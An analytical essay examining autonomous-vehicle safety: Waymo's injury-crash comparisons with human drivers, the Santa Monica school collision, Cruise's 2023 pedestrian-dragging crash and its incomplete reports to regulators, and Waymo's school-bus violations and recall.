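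These results fit the Chandler simulations quite well. In those simulations, the software avoided every crash it could have started by running a light or speeding, and on the road the largest reductions are in single-vehicle and intersection crashes. The smallest reduction in injuries is in rear-end crashes, which make up nearly half of Waymo's injury crashes and which its avoidance tests cover least. Although Waymo has refined its method along the way, the overall advantage has persisted as mileage has grown 38-fold, so luck in a small early sample cannot explain it.

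Waymo pools the miles from all its software versions because dividing them would leave too few crashes to compare. A new version could therefore be worse for months without changing the overall crash rate much. Crash rates also leave out violations that happened to hurt nobody, such as passing a stopped school bus.

### How the human benchmark works

The 82% depends as much on the estimate for human drivers as on Waymo's own count. For that estimate, Waymo starts with police crash records and mileage for passenger vehicles in the counties where it operates, excluding freeways. It counts crashed vehicles rather than crashes. If two people each drive 100 miles and hit each other, each has crashed once in 100 miles. A robotaxi that crashes once in 100 miles has the same rate, but it would look twice as bad if the human collision were counted as one crash in 200 miles.

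The comparison also adjusts for unreported crashes. Federal researchers estimate that 32% of injury crashes between human drivers are never reported to police, while Waymo has to report every one. Correcting for this raises the benchmark from about 2.6 to 3.77 injury crashes per million miles, compared with Waymo's 0.67. Without the correction, Waymo's rate would still be about 74% lower than the benchmark. The estimate is national and may not suit every city, but even a large error in it would leave most of the difference.

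Waymo also weights the human benchmark toward the districts where its cars drive most. People crash more often in dense areas, so a citywide average would be too low a benchmark for robotaxis that drive mostly downtown. This adjustment matters most in San Francisco, where the benchmark is 6.71 injury crashes per million miles, compared with 1.95 in Phoenix. San Francisco accounts for 30% of Waymo's miles but 54% of the injury crashes expected from human drivers. Excluding the city reduces Waymo's overall advantage from 82% to about 73%.

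People crash more often late at night, but Waymo still cannot adjust the benchmark for time of day because the mileage data are annual averages. The benchmark also includes drunk drivers, and no one has comparable mileage for sober drivers alone. It includes old cars too. The insurer Swiss Re and Waymo studied insurance claims over 25 million miles and compared the robotaxis with cars from model years 2018 to 2021. Waymo had 90% fewer injury claims than those newer cars and 92% fewer than cars in general, which suggests that modern safety equipment explains little of the gap.

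Professional drivers would be another fair comparison. *Initial Indications of Safety of Driverless Automated Driving Systems* (2024) compared early driverless cars in San Francisco with human ride-hailing drivers. Waymo crashed less often per mile than the human drivers, while Cruise crashed considerably more often. Waymo had driven only about a million miles in its pilot, but the difference between the companies is a reason not to treat one company's record as evidence about the technology in general.

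### What independent researchers found

The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research group funded by American insurers, made its own comparison with human drivers. IIHS's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) reports that Waymo's cars had 68% fewer crashes of the kind people normally report to the police, over about 50 million driverless miles between 2021 and 2024. They had 81% fewer injury crashes, almost the same as Waymo's figure.

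The results varied by city. Waymo's rate of police-reportable crashes was 76% lower than the human rate in Phoenix but only 35% lower in San Francisco. In Austin it was 4% higher, though the sample was small. Waymo's own figure for San Francisco is a 90% reduction, but it covers only injury crashes, and many police-reportable crashes injure nobody. Waymo also gives extra weight to dense districts, which may widen the gap between the two San Francisco figures.

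IIHS mainly criticized the federal data. Companies must report crashes but not mileage, so the researchers could calculate a crash rate only for Waymo, which voluntarily reports its mileage. They also had to decide for each crash whether a reasonable person would have called the police, and judged that 22% of the 736 public-road crashes in their sample met that standard. IIHS president David Harkey called the cars safer than human drivers "on a limited scale" but said the current system could not support continuous monitoring of a large expansion.

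Jang (2026), in *Where ADS Crashes Differ*, also found that operators, who write the crash descriptions in these reports, often leave out important facts. Jang used a language model to assess from the descriptions whether each crash was worth reporting to the police. It classified 46% of the crashes that involved a police agency as not worth reporting, because their descriptions never mentioned the police. Researchers who rely on the descriptions alone will therefore count too few serious crashes and make the cars look safer than they are.

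Empty cars also complicate the comparison of injuries. About half of the driverless crashes in Jang's data involved a car with nobody inside who could be hurt. Somebody was hurt in 28% of the driverless crashes that Jang compared, against 66% of the crashes with human drivers. When the driverless car had passengers, the figure was 44%, so empty cars account for about 42% of the gap. Fewer people get hurt when a car travels empty, which is a real benefit, but it doesn't show that the software drives better.

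Waymo reasonably replies that airbags fire whether or not anyone is inside, and airbag crashes are also 82% lower. Jang also found evidence that favours the cars. In the more serious rear-end crashes, other vehicles hit driverless cars from behind about eight times as often as driverless cars hit the vehicle in front. Sudden braking by the driverless cars could produce the same pattern, but Jang found no sign of this in the data.

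### What the miles can say about deaths

Waymo does not report deaths separately because it has too few miles for a statistically meaningful comparison. Even with no deaths, it would need 275 million miles by Kalra and Paddock's formula, slightly more than its total.

The combined figure for serious injuries and deaths is much more informative. Waymo's cars had three such crashes where human drivers would have had 58. If the benchmark is right, the true reduction is unlikely to be smaller than about 85%, even allowing for chance. A car that so rarely causes serious injuries probably does not kill people at the human rate. Waymo adds that its cars avoid speeding, drunk driving and phone use, which are leading causes of fatal crashes.

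Waymo's record is strong evidence about injuries on city streets but only suggestive evidence about deaths. A rare software fault that kills people in situations the cars have rarely encountered would hardly show up in it. The record also doesn't include freeways, and a mistake at 65 mph is far more likely to be fatal than one at 25 mph.

### The child in Santa Monica

At about 8:30 a.m. on January 23, 2026, a Waymo car dropped off a passenger outside an elementary school in Santa Monica, California. It then turned left, empty, onto 24th Street, where five vehicles were queuing in the opposite lane. A nine-year-old girl got out of the last one and ran across the road between it and the Chevrolet Suburban in front. The Waymo car, travelling at 17 mph, braked but hit her with its front right corner, causing a minor injury.

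These details come from the National Transportation Safety Board's (NTSB) preliminary findings, as reported in the Santa Monica Daily Press article *Federal safety board releases preliminary findings in Waymo-student collision near elementary school*. The girl fell, walked to the kerb and reported minor injuries. The speed limit there was 25 mph, but a 15 mph school zone ended about 40 feet (12 metres) behind the point of impact.

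Waymo said the car had slowed to under 6 mph before it hit the girl, and its model estimated that a fully attentive human driver in the same situation would have hit her at about 14 mph. If both figures are right, the software reacted very well and probably spared her a worse injury. But the modeled driver starts at 17 mph, the speed the ADS had already chosen. The comparison therefore shows how well the car responded once she appeared, but not whether that speed was sensible on that street at that time of day.

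A rough calculation suggests that Waymo's car would have stopped before reaching her if it had been travelling at the school zone's 15 mph. When a car brakes at a given rate over a given distance, the square of its speed falls by the same amount whatever its starting speed. Waymo's car slowed from 17 mph to about 6, and 17² − 6² = 253. The square root of 253 is about 16, so a car braking the same way from 16 mph would have stopped just as it reached her.

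The same calculation for the model driver gives 17² − 14² = 93, so if this slower-reacting driver had approached at 10 mph, the impact would have been at less than 3 mph, slower than the ADS's impact from 17 mph. It would probably have been slower still, because a slower car travels less far before its driver reacts. The girl had also nearly crossed the car's path when it hit her, so a car arriving a moment later might have missed her. The calculation relies on Waymo's own speeds and assumes that she would have appeared at the same distance ahead.

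The warning signs before the crash were unusually clear. It was drop-off time, children and a crossing guard were nearby, and the car had just stopped outside the school. A lower speed is easy to recommend in hindsight, and the car was already 8 mph below the limit. A robotaxi that crawled past every queue would also frustrate other drivers and might tempt some into risky overtaking. But passing the five queuing vehicles at 10 mph instead of 17 would have taken about three seconds longer, and many careful parents would slow down that much without thinking. Ullrich and colleagues use almost the same street scene to explain why a legal speed can be too fast.

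Waymo could have foreseen the hazard, because it had been testing its software since at least 2022 against pedestrians who emerge from behind stopped and double-parked vehicles. Those tests measured how well the car reacted. To also test whether a car approaches such places sensibly, a developer needs a different pass mark, such as the speed a careful local driver would choose before anyone steps out.

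NHTSA is asking much the same thing. It is investigating whether the car was appropriately cautious near a school at drop-off time, how Waymo intends its cars to behave in and around school zones, and what the car did after the impact. The NTSB is separately investigating the probable cause and intends to recommend ways to prevent similar crashes. Neither agency appears to have published a conclusion yet, although NHTSA's eight-month target for a preliminary evaluation passed in late September 2026.

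## Cruise in San Francisco, 2023: regulation that depends on the company's report

Waymo told NHTSA about the Santa Monica collision on the day it happened. Cruise, a robotaxi company controlled by General Motors, also briefed the agency within a day of the worst crash in its history. But Cruise's staff did not mention that the car had dragged an injured woman along the street. She survived with severe injuries.

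Most of the public evidence is in two reports that Cruise (2024) commissioned and released. Exponent, an engineering consultancy, examined what the car did, and the law firm Quinn Emanuel examined what the company told officials. A commentary from Stanford CIS describes Exponent as known for working with defendants and notes that the firm's report is heavily redacted. In *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash*, Koopman (2024) combines the two reports and advises readers to assume that both present Cruise as favorably as possible.

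### How the car came to hit her

At 9:29 p.m. on October 2, 2023, an empty Cruise car and a Nissan with a human driver set off side by side from a traffic light in downtown San Francisco. A woman was crossing the far side of the intersection against the pedestrian signal. She walked through the Cruise car's lane and stopped in the Nissan's lane because oncoming traffic blocked her way. The Nissan's driver hit her without braking, throwing her into the path of the Cruise car, and then fled.

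| Seconds from the Cruise car's impact | Cruise car's speed | Event |
|---|---|---|
| −7.9 | 5.5 mph | The woman steps onto the crosswalk; the car keeps accelerating |
| −5.3 | 13.5 mph | She leaves the car's lane |
| −4.8 | about 15 mph | The software predicts paths for her and the Nissan that could meet, but does not consider a collision between them |
| −2.9 | 17.6 mph | The Nissan hits her at 21.7 mph |
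| −0.78 | 18.4 mph | She lands in the car's lane, about 6.5 metres ahead |
| −0.25 | 19.1 mph | The ADS commands braking and steering |
| 0 | 18.6 mph | The car's front bumper hits her |
| +1.78 | 0 | The car stops |
| +1.83 | rising to 7.7 mph | The car starts to pull over, dragging her |
| +8.8 | 0 | The car stops again, 20 feet (6 metres) further on |

Exponent calculated that the car could have avoided her only by commanding the brakes the instant she landed. People take more than a second to react even to a hazard they expect, so a human driver would probably have hit her too.

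Koopman examines an earlier moment, when the car more than doubled its speed while the pedestrian was crossing its lane because its software predicted that she would be clear in time. California law requires drivers approaching a pedestrian in a crosswalk to take due care and slow down or otherwise protect the pedestrian, so the car may have broken it. A rough calculation from the recorded speeds suggests that if the car had stayed at 13.5 mph after she left its lane, it would have been about 13 metres away when she landed, twice the actual distance. Even with the same half-second delay before braking, it would have stopped several metres short of her. Many human drivers would also have sped up once she was out of their lane, but few would have carried on at the same speed after watching another car hit her.

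### Why the car moved again

After a crash, Cruise's software estimated the collision's severity, based partly on the type of object and which side of the car it had struck, and then chose how to stop. In this crash, a side impact led the car to pull over to the outermost lane, a milder response than the emergency stop that a frontal impact would have triggered.

After the Nissan hit the woman, the software mostly lost track of her as a pedestrian. This did not affect its choice of response, because the crash response treated every object that was not a vehicle or similarly large as a person. The error was in her position. The software located an impact by the object's tracked position just before contact, but the woman was so low and so close to the bumper that the lidar could detect only one raised leg, bent out towards the next lane. The software therefore placed her beside the car and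 recorded a side impact.

Even then, the car did not need to move again, since it had already stopped in the outermost lane. But the edge of that lane was mislabeled in Cruise's map, so the software classified the position as unacceptable, and the car set off again a twentieth of a second after it stopped.

A side camera showed the woman's feet and lower legs the whole time. The software briefly detected them but never identified or tracked them. Her body resisted the car's movement, which made a wheel spin. About four seconds after the car set off, the software registered the mismatch between the wheels as a fault and stopped the car. Otherwise the car might have gone on for up to 100 feet (30 metres).

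Exponent found no hardware failure or software fault that contributed to the crash, so more reliable components would not have helped the pedestrian. In the terms of ISO 21448, the weakness was a design that relied on an object's tracked position even when the sensors could barely detect the object. The triggering condition was a person low on the ground against the bumper.

### A person under the car

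Cruise employees called the scenario "unrealistic" and an "insane hypothetical" while discussing whether the car could have tracked the pedestrian. The full chain of events was unusual, but a hazard review did not have to predict it. The hazard was a car that starts moving with someone underneath, and any frontal collision with a pedestrian can put someone there.

A review should have covered the danger of pulling over with a person trapped under or against the car. Cruise's engineers had written instructions for the seconds after hitting a person, so they accepted that such crashes could happen. An analyst using STPA would ask when the command to pull over creates a hazard, and this case is one of the first answers. Exponent concluded that an alert human driver would have noticed the impact and investigated before driving on.

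Neither commissioned report covered Cruise's safety processes, so it is still unclear whether the company overlooked the risk or knowingly accepted it. Koopman's *Lessons from the Cruise Robotaxi Pedestrian Dragging Mishap* (2024) argues that developers should use hazard analysis to find such rare but severe situations and resolve them before they occur on public roads.

The precaution would also have caused little disruption, given that a pedestrian had just been hit. The car could have stayed where it was, blocking one lane a little longer, until a remote assistant had looked at the scene. Assistants in Arizona connected to the car within five seconds of the impact, and one later described seeing the woman flung onto the bonnet and hearing the bumps. By then the car was already moving. Cruise had faced months of complaints about cars that blocked streets and obstructed fire crews, and Koopman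 suggests that this criticism may have encouraged the immediate pull-over.

### What Cruise told the authorities

At 3:45 a.m. on October 3, a Cruise engineer posted a message that the car had moved with the woman beneath it. More than 100 employees knew this before the company first met with officials. In notes for the NHTSA meeting, staff called the movement the "biggest issue candidly". They planned to play a 45-second video of the whole event and wait for questions.

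| Audience | What Cruise disclosed | What followed |
|---|---|---|
| Reporters, October 3 | A clip that ended before the dragging, and a statement that the car stopped immediately after the impact | Forbes reported the dragging on October 6, citing a local politician |
| NHTSA, morning of October 3 | The video, which kept freezing; nobody mentioned the dragging | Cruise sent the full video that afternoon |
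| California Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV), later that morning | Most Cruise witnesses said they played the full video; the DMV said it ended at the first stop | The DMV learned of the dragging from another agency and received the full video on October 13 |
| City transport, police and fire officials, that afternoon | The full video, without interruptions | Officials noticed the second movement and asked about it |
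| NHTSA, written reports of October 3 and 11 | A description that left out the dragging | Cruise added it on November 3 |

The written reports are the clearest failure, since internet connection problems could not have affected them. NHTSA's form called for details from before, during and after the crash. A paralegal drafted the first report and senior staff approved it. In the second, Cruise stated that there were no updates.

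Quinn Emanuel blamed poor leadership, bad judgement and an adversarial attitude to regulators, but concluded that the evidence did not establish that Cruise intended to mislead them. The best evidence for that view is that Cruise sent NHTSA the full video on the first day, which a company trying to hide it would be unlikely to do. However, one witness recalled a colleague saying after the DMV meeting that "we dodged a bullet", and the law firm did not interview any regulators.

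Cruise also kept its cars on the road. On October 3, its safety and engineering teams asked whether to ground the fleet until they had a fix. The chief executive, Kyle Vogt, and the chief operating officer decided that the data did not justify it. Vogt reportedly called the crash an "edge case".

### From suspension to closure

On October 16, NHTSA opened an investigation into whether Cruise's cars were cautious enough around pedestrians. On October 24, the DMV suspended Cruise's driverless permits with immediate effect, citing the behaviour of the car and the company's failure to disclose the pull-over. To get the permits back, Cruise had to show, among other things, what it had changed in its hazard analysis for pedestrians and other vulnerable road users.

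Cruise then stopped driverless service in every city and, on November 2, filed a recall of 950 driving systems. It said its new software would have kept the car stationary after the October 2 collision. The recall covered the car's response to a crash, not its acceleration towards the crosswalk or its failure to anticipate the first collision. Vogt resigned, and the company dismissed nine executives and laid off 24% of its staff, according to Axios' *Cruise "deeply remorseful" after scathing report on robotaxi pedestrian incident* (2024).

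The penalties for the false reports came about a year after the crash. In NHTSA's *Consent Order* of September 2024, Cruise agreed to pay $1.5 million and accept at least two years of extra oversight. It had reviewed its earlier crash reports and added missing details to four of them. In November, Cruise settled with federal prosecutors, admitting that it had submitted a false report to influence a federal investigation and agreeing to pay a $500,000 criminal fine. That admission is hard to reconcile with Quinn Emanuel's more charitable conclusion.

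These fines were much smaller than the injured woman's compensation, which Koopman puts at a reported $8 million to $12 million. Although liability did not prevent the injury, it worked fairly well in Shavell's terms, because the victim could identify a company that was able to pay.

In December 2024, General Motors stopped funding Cruise's robotaxi business, citing the cost of expanding it and growing competition. The crash probably contributed, because it led Cruise to lose its permits, its leadership and a year of progress. A company closer to making money might have survived those losses. Cruise never resumed driverless service for the public, so the recall software was never properly tested on the road.

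### The Standing General Order

NHTSA could penalise Cruise for its omissions because the agency's 2021 Standing General Order requires developers and operators to report certain crashes. NHTSA uses the reports to look for patterns and systematic problems that may point to a safety defect.

A company must report a crash that caused an injury or enough property damage if the ADS was in use at any time within 30 seconds of the crash. Because of the 30-second window, a company can't leave out a crash on the grounds that the system switched itself off just before impact. The order also covers Level 2 driver assistance, but only for more serious crashes.

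In 2023, Cruise had one day to file its first report and had to update it on the tenth day. A 2025 amendment kept the basic structure but eased several duties, according to Sidley's *NHTSA Announces New Policies to Promote Autonomous Vehicles*. Since June 16, 2025, companies have had five days to report the most serious crashes, such as those that kill someone or send someone to hospital. They report less serious ADS crashes monthly. According to the Automotive Service Association's *Federal Government Announces Less Stringent Rules for Autonomous Vehicles* (2025), they no longer have to report an ADS crash that injures nobody and causes less than $1,000 of damage. For Level 2 systems, the order no longer covers a crash merely because a car needed towing. Consumer Reports' *Transportation Department keeps in place vital car crash reporting program* criticised that change and said the agency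 should strengthen the programme instead.

The longer deadline would have made little difference in Cruise's case. The company knew about the dragging within seven hours and still left it out of the report it filed nine days after the crash. A company that wants to be accurate may write a better report in five days than in one, although the regulator loses four days in which it could act.

The order has larger gaps. It covers only crashes, so a robotaxi can block a fire engine or pass a stopped school bus without triggering a report. NHTSA's October 2023 investigation of Cruise began with four incidents involving pedestrians, and the agency knew of two of them only from social media. The order also does not require companies to report mileage, and the lack of that data hampered the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety. Under the consent order, Cruise had to report its mileage by postal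 area, along with important software updates and known traffic violations. NHTSA evidently considers such information useful, but it got this data from Cruise only through a penalty settlement.

The company also writes the report on its own crash, and these reports can contain quite basic mistakes. NHTSA found that some companies had reported Level 2 systems as automated driving systems, and vice versa. A regulator looking for patterns in hundreds of reports cannot easily notice when one omits something it should have included.

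### Acting within weeks

Regulation driven by incidents therefore depends on what companies disclose, unless somebody else sees what happened, as people did in San Francisco. Firefighters freed the woman, city officials watched the uninterrupted video, and a politician spoke to a reporter. But if a car nearly hits someone on an empty street, the company's logs may be the only evidence.

A defender of this approach can reply that it still worked quickly. The DMV took the cars off California's roads 22 days after the crash, and Cruise filed its recall nine days later. Both happened far sooner than the eight months NHTSA targets for a preliminary evaluation. What happened to Cruise also gave other developers a strong reason to be candid.

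The reply is good, but much of the DMV's speed came from the permit. The DMV could withdraw its permission at once and require Cruise to show that it had corrected the problem. NHTSA, which had no permit to withdraw, received the full video on the first day and opened its investigation 13 days later, so better disclosure would not necessarily have brought faster federal action.

It is also uncertain how quickly the DMV would have acted against an honest company. Koopman thinks the DMV arguably suspended Cruise more because it felt deceived than because of the crash. If so, an honest developer with the same defect might have kept its cars on the road for months while officials studied the problem.

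Fast action after one incident may also fail to address the next hazard. In August 2023, after a Cruise car collided with a fire engine, the DMV restricted the size of the fleet. That reduced the number of cars that could hit someone but did not change what a car would do after hitting them. The DMV asked about Cruise's hazard analysis in its conditions for reinstatement. It could have asked the same question, including what the car does after hitting a pedestrian, before granting the driverless permit.

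## Waymo and stopped school buses, 2025–2026

Waymo's trouble with stopped school buses is a better test of whether a correction holds than Cruise's recall, because Cruise's robotaxi business closed before anyone could see whether its recall software worked on the road. Waymo updated its software in November 2025 and kept its cars in service, and cameras on the buses recorded how they drove after the update.

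American school buses often let children off at the roadside, and some then have to cross the street. The bus driver turns on flashing red lights and swings out a stop sign. Other drivers must stop, in both directions on an undivided road, and wait until the signals are turned off. Passing a loading bus is illegal in all 50 states, according to The Verge's *Why Waymo is having a hard time stopping for school buses* (2026).

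### One incident in Atlanta

NHTSA's *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025) describes an incident in Atlanta, Georgia, on September 22, 2025. A driverless Waymo car approached the right side of a stopped school bus from a side street and stopped. It then steered around the front of the bus, near children who were getting off, and drove away along the bus's left side, past the extended stop arm. The agency learned of the incident from a media report and opened a preliminary evaluation, PE25013, on October 17.

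*Feds ask Waymo about robotaxis repeatedly passing school buses in Austin* reports that Waymo said the bus was partly blocking a driveway and the car could not see the flashing lights or the stop sign. The obstructed view is plausible for the first few seconds, because the stop arm is on the left side of the bus. But the car also drove past the crossing arm, a bar that swings out from the front bumper to keep children where the bus driver can see them.

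NHTSA had evidence of only one incident but judged it highly likely that there had been others. Waymo's cars were driving about two million miles a week, and it would have been a remarkable coincidence if the only such incident had made the news.

### Nineteen violations in Austin

The school district in Austin, Texas, had much better evidence. In 2024 it had installed cameras on all 519 of its buses to catch drivers who passed them illegally, according to School Transportation News' *Waymo Driverless Vehicles Continue to Illegally Pass School Buses*. On November 20, 2025, the district's lawyers wrote to Waymo about 19 violations by its cars since the start of the school year, an average of 1.5 a week. In one, a car drove past a bus moments after a student crossed in front of the car, while the student was still in the road. In the letter, Austin ISD's *Continuing Violations of Texas Transportation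 Code § 545.066* (2025), the district demanded that Waymo stop driving from 5:20 to 9:30 a.m. and from 3 to 7 p.m. until it could guarantee that its cars would obey the law.

Five of the 19 violations came after November 5, when Waymo had assured the district that software updates were in place. Those five are weaker evidence against the update than later violations are, because Waymo was still installing it across the fleet until November 17. The district reported another violation on December 1, according to the AI Incident Database, and its total had reached 24 by mid-January.

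Waymo refused to stop driving during those hours. The district's police chief said the company disagreed with the district's assessment of the risk. On November 24, the head of NHTSA's defects office asked Waymo whether it had stopped, whether it had a fix and whether it would file a recall (Topka, 2025, *School Bus Follow Up Austin*). Waymo announced a recall on December 5 and again said it would not suspend service (Axios, 2025, *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing*).

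In its letter, the district asked for a pause of more than eight hours a day, including both rush hours. Some critics suggested it was asking for less. Missy Cummings, who directs a robotics centre at George Mason University, told The Verge that a pause would take about 45 minutes each morning and afternoon.

But Waymo had less costly options. Koopman suggests in *The Waymo School Bus Problem* that it could have avoided scheduled bus stops at the times buses used them, put safety drivers in the cars, or treated every stopped school bus as if it were loading. He notes that the district has apparently had a bus-tracking app since 2016. Avoiding the buses would have narrowed the operational design domain (ODD), as Waymo did within a day of the San Antonio flood. The district's tickets gave the company little financial reason to do so, since 24 tickets at $300 each would total $7,200.

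### Why a stopped car moved off

Waymo recalled 3,067 fifth-generation driving systems. Its report to NHTSA, *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), describes cars that had stopped or were stopping for a school bus and then drove on while the bus's signals were still active.

Waymo designs its cars to avoid blocking priority vehicles, such as public buses and school buses. This is a sensible aim, given the months of complaints about Cruise cars blocking fire crews. In a software release dated August 20, 2025, Waymo changed how its cars predict other road users' intentions. After the change, the software sometimes classified a car waiting for a school bus as blocking the bus or another priority vehicle, and the car moved to get out of the way.

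The features that keep the car from blocking others predated the August release and had not caused this behaviour before. Combining them with the new predictions created the hazard, so engineers who checked each part separately could have missed it. STPA is designed to find such interactions.

The correction stopped the software from prioritizing clearing the way over staying stopped for an active school bus. Koopman points out that a loading bus won't move until its driver closes the door and turns off the signals, so the car had no reason to move. A car following a rule to stay stopped while the signals are on would not need to predict what the bus will do.

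| Date in 2025 | Event |
|---|---|
| Mid-September | Waymo deploys the August release broadly |
| September 22 | A car slows to 5 mph for a school bus, then drives on; Waymo later identifies this as the first known case of the defect |
| October | Engineers investigate a rise in cars passing buses and find the cause |
| October 30 | A safety committee decides to correct the software outside the normal release schedule |
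| November 5 to 17 | Waymo updates all affected cars |
| December 2 | The Safety Board decides on a recall, after reviewing how often human drivers pass buses |
| December 10 | Waymo files the recall report |

Waymo corrected its fleet eight weeks after the first known case, much faster than owners of ordinary cars usually get a repair. The December recall only formally reported the November software update, which every affected car already had. Koopman nevertheless counts the update and the recall as two failed fixes.

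The defect described in the recall report probably explains only some of the violations. Koopman says many of the videos show cars that never visibly stop or even slow down. Waymo linked 12 citations to the defect, fewer than the 19 violations Austin alone had recorded. Its engineers also found the defect while studying "increased rates" of cars passing buses with the stop arm out, which implies that some cars had done so before the August release. If the cars were passing buses for several reasons, correcting one would reduce the violations but not end them.

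### What a test before release could have caught

Stopping for a school bus is a written legal duty, so Waymo did not have to imagine the hazard. The requirement is also easy to test, because a school bus displays its own signals and a developer can hire one. At a flooded road, by contrast, the car has to judge the depth of the water. In early December 2025, the Austin school district lent Waymo seven buses from different manufacturers, and Waymo tested two cars with them in the district's parking lot for four hours. A developer could run such a test before any incident.

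If engineers had ended each test run as soon as the car stopped, the August release could have passed every time. To catch the fault, they would have had to continue each run until the bus turned off its signals, and include situations in which the car seemed to be blocking someone, such as a narrow street with a second bus waiting behind the car.

Waymo could also have replayed old encounters with school buses in simulation, using both the old and the new software. It could have drawn these encounters from the more than 100 million miles it had driven by July 2025. Any encounter in which only the new version kept driving would have been worth investigating, even if nobody had anticipated the cause. Waymo has not said whether it ran this kind of comparison on the August release.

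The timing of the release may have made the problem harder to spot. Most American schools close for the summer, so cars testing new software on the road in June and July would have met few school buses loading children. Waymo then deployed the release widely a few weeks into the school year.

A per-mile average can also hide the fault. Waymo's release criteria include how often the software is likely to break traffic law, but the 12 citations came over about seven weeks in which the fleet drove roughly 14 million miles, so the rate looks negligible at one per 1.2 million miles. The share of loading buses that the cars passed illegally is a more useful measure. If the cars had met 1,200 such buses in those weeks, for example, they would have been cited at one in every hundred. On December 3, NHTSA asked how many times each car had encountered a stopped school bus (*Information Request ID PE25013-1*,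 2025).

Cummings suspects that Waymo shifted from separate modules towards a single learned system. She told The Verge that the incidents had "all the hallmarks of problems when you change architecture", and Koopman raises the same possibility. The new prediction method described in the recall report is consistent with this, but a company can change how its cars predict without replacing the rest of the software. Waymo says it uses a mixture of the two designs.

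In *NTSB Investigates Waymo School Bus Incidents*, Koopman proposes a federal standard with basic tests of how self-driving cars handle school buses, red lights, pedestrian crossings and railway crossings. He accepts that passing would not prove a car safe, but thinks the tests would keep clearly incapable cars off the road. An update introduced the school bus fault, so a single test before that update would not have caught it. Cars would have to repeat the test after any update that could affect how they respond to a school bus.

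### A wrong answer from Michigan

At about 7:55 a.m. on January 12, 2026, a school bus stopped on East Oltorf Street in Austin to pick up students, with its red lights flashing and two stop arms out. An empty Waymo car coming the other way was the first vehicle to stop for it. Three cars travelling in the same direction as the bus then passed it in the lane beside it.

NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026) gives a preliminary account of the incident. The Waymo car sent remote assistance the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" Another car then passed the bus, this time on the Waymo car's side of the road. After that, an agent in Novi, Michigan, answered "No." The Waymo car drove past the extended stop arms, and the car behind followed.

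The November update could not have prevented this violation, because the automated driving system (ADS) had stopped and waited, and it moved only after the agent gave it false information. The NTSB has not yet explained the agent's mistake. Poor visibility on the street is an unlikely reason, since it was daylight and the weather was clear.

Remote assistance therefore exposes the car to human error. Agents who were right 99% of the time would still wrongly release a car at one in every hundred active buses they were asked about. A wrong "No" is also far more dangerous than a wrong "Yes", because it can send the car towards a child rather than keep it waiting a little longer. So the car could accept a "Yes" immediately but act on a "No" only after a second agent had confirmed it or the car's own cameras had detected no flashing lights for several seconds.

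NHTSA had already asked Waymo on December 3 what role remote assistance agents played around stopped school buses, and what criteria the agents or the software used to decide that a car could proceed. Waymo had until January 20 to answer, eight days after the agent's mistake.

The district reported another violation on January 14, involving a bus on a route for students with special needs. On January 19, a camera recorded a Waymo car driving past a bus in the opposite lane while children waited to cross and board. That month the NTSB opened its own investigation, which covers the January 12 event and similar incidents in Austin. Koopman expects the final report to take 12 to 24 months.

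At a Senate hearing soon afterwards, Waymo's chief safety officer, Mauricio Peña, said the company was evaluating each incident and had already added further fixes to its software. He also said it was working with the district to collect data on different lighting patterns. This suggests that some cars had trouble recognising the signals, a different fault from the one in the recall.

### Waymo's defence

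Waymo's main defence is that none of its cars hit anyone while passing a school bus. In the recall report, the company acknowledged that driving past could increase the risk of a collision compared with remaining stopped, but said the sensors and software for detecting and avoiding people remained fully functional. Peña said he was confident that Waymo's cars were safer around school buses than human drivers are, according to Claims Journal's *Waymo Probed by US Safety Agency Over Austin School Bus Mishaps* (2026). He could also cite the company's low rate of pedestrian injuries.

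The absence of collisions is weak evidence of safety. NHTSA attributed 61 deaths between 2000 and 2023 to vehicles illegally passing school buses, about 2.5 a year nationwide. The Austin district now records a little over 7,000 illegal passes a year. Even if no violations occurred elsewhere in the country, there would be only about one death per 2,800 violations. Careless human drivers could also pass a few dozen buses without hitting anyone. In Waymo's favor, the same figures indicate that each violation probably carried a small risk of death.

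Fast reactions may not be enough if a child steps out from in front of the bus, as the Santa Monica collision showed. Children leaving a bus also have a particular reason to step out, because they take the bus's signals to mean that traffic has stopped.

The comparison with human drivers is harder to settle. On January 12, five human drivers passed the same bus as the Waymo car. Koopman estimates that the 24 violations came from a fleet of about 200 cars in Austin, or 12 for every hundred cars, while about 1% of the area's human drivers had been caught. But each robotaxi drives roughly 140 miles a day, based on NHTSA's figures of two million miles a week and about 2,000 cars. That is about four times as far as a private car driven 12,000 miles a year. Adjusting for distance reduces Koopman's twelvefold gap to about threefold, a very rough figure, with human drivers still having the lower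 rate. The recall report does not include the human violation rates that Waymo's Safety Board reviewed.

Koopman also argues that people learn faster from their mistakes, because about 98% of drivers who received a ticket for passing a bus in the first semester did not receive a second. This is weak evidence, since the great majority of drivers never receive one. The annual total, which was 10,000 to 12,000 before the district installed the cameras, is better evidence that they work.

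Koopman's stronger argument is that a robotaxi has to be no more dangerous than a careful, skilled person would be in each kind of situation it meets, so a good overall record would not excuse repeated failures at school buses. This seems right here, because stopping for a school bus delays a passenger by perhaps a minute and doesn't lead to more crashes elsewhere.

### Recall query RQ26006

On November 6, 2026, NHTSA closed its evaluation and opened recall query RQ26006 into 2,895 of the fifth-generation cars. It is assessing whether the remedy was adequate and what caused the later incidents, according to Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026). Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the* (2026) quotes the agency's filing, which describes "a large number of reported incidents," most of them after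 November 17, 2025, when Waymo finished the update. NHTSA is keeping the total confidential.

The "majority" may be quite a large number. At least 14 of Austin's 19 violations happened before the update was complete. If NHTSA counted all of those, it must know of at least 15 incidents afterwards, well above the handful that the district had reported by January. But the agency may have counted differently, since its summary lists only eight citations from Austin.

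The update may have helped even though most of the incidents happened after it. The faulty release was in wide use for about two months, while nearly a year passed between the update and the query, so the cars could have passed buses less often and still had more incidents in total. To measure the update's effect, NHTSA needs the number of loading buses the cars met in each period, which it requested in December.

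Waymo says that it has made significant improvements around school buses and has received no citations since March. The lack of citations is fairly good evidence of improvement in Austin, because every district bus has a camera and the period covers the end of one school year and the start of another. It is weaker evidence in places without such cameras, where a police officer or bystander usually has to see the violation. The Atlanta schools recorded six violations, but Koopman says that reports there depend on observers seeing them happen.

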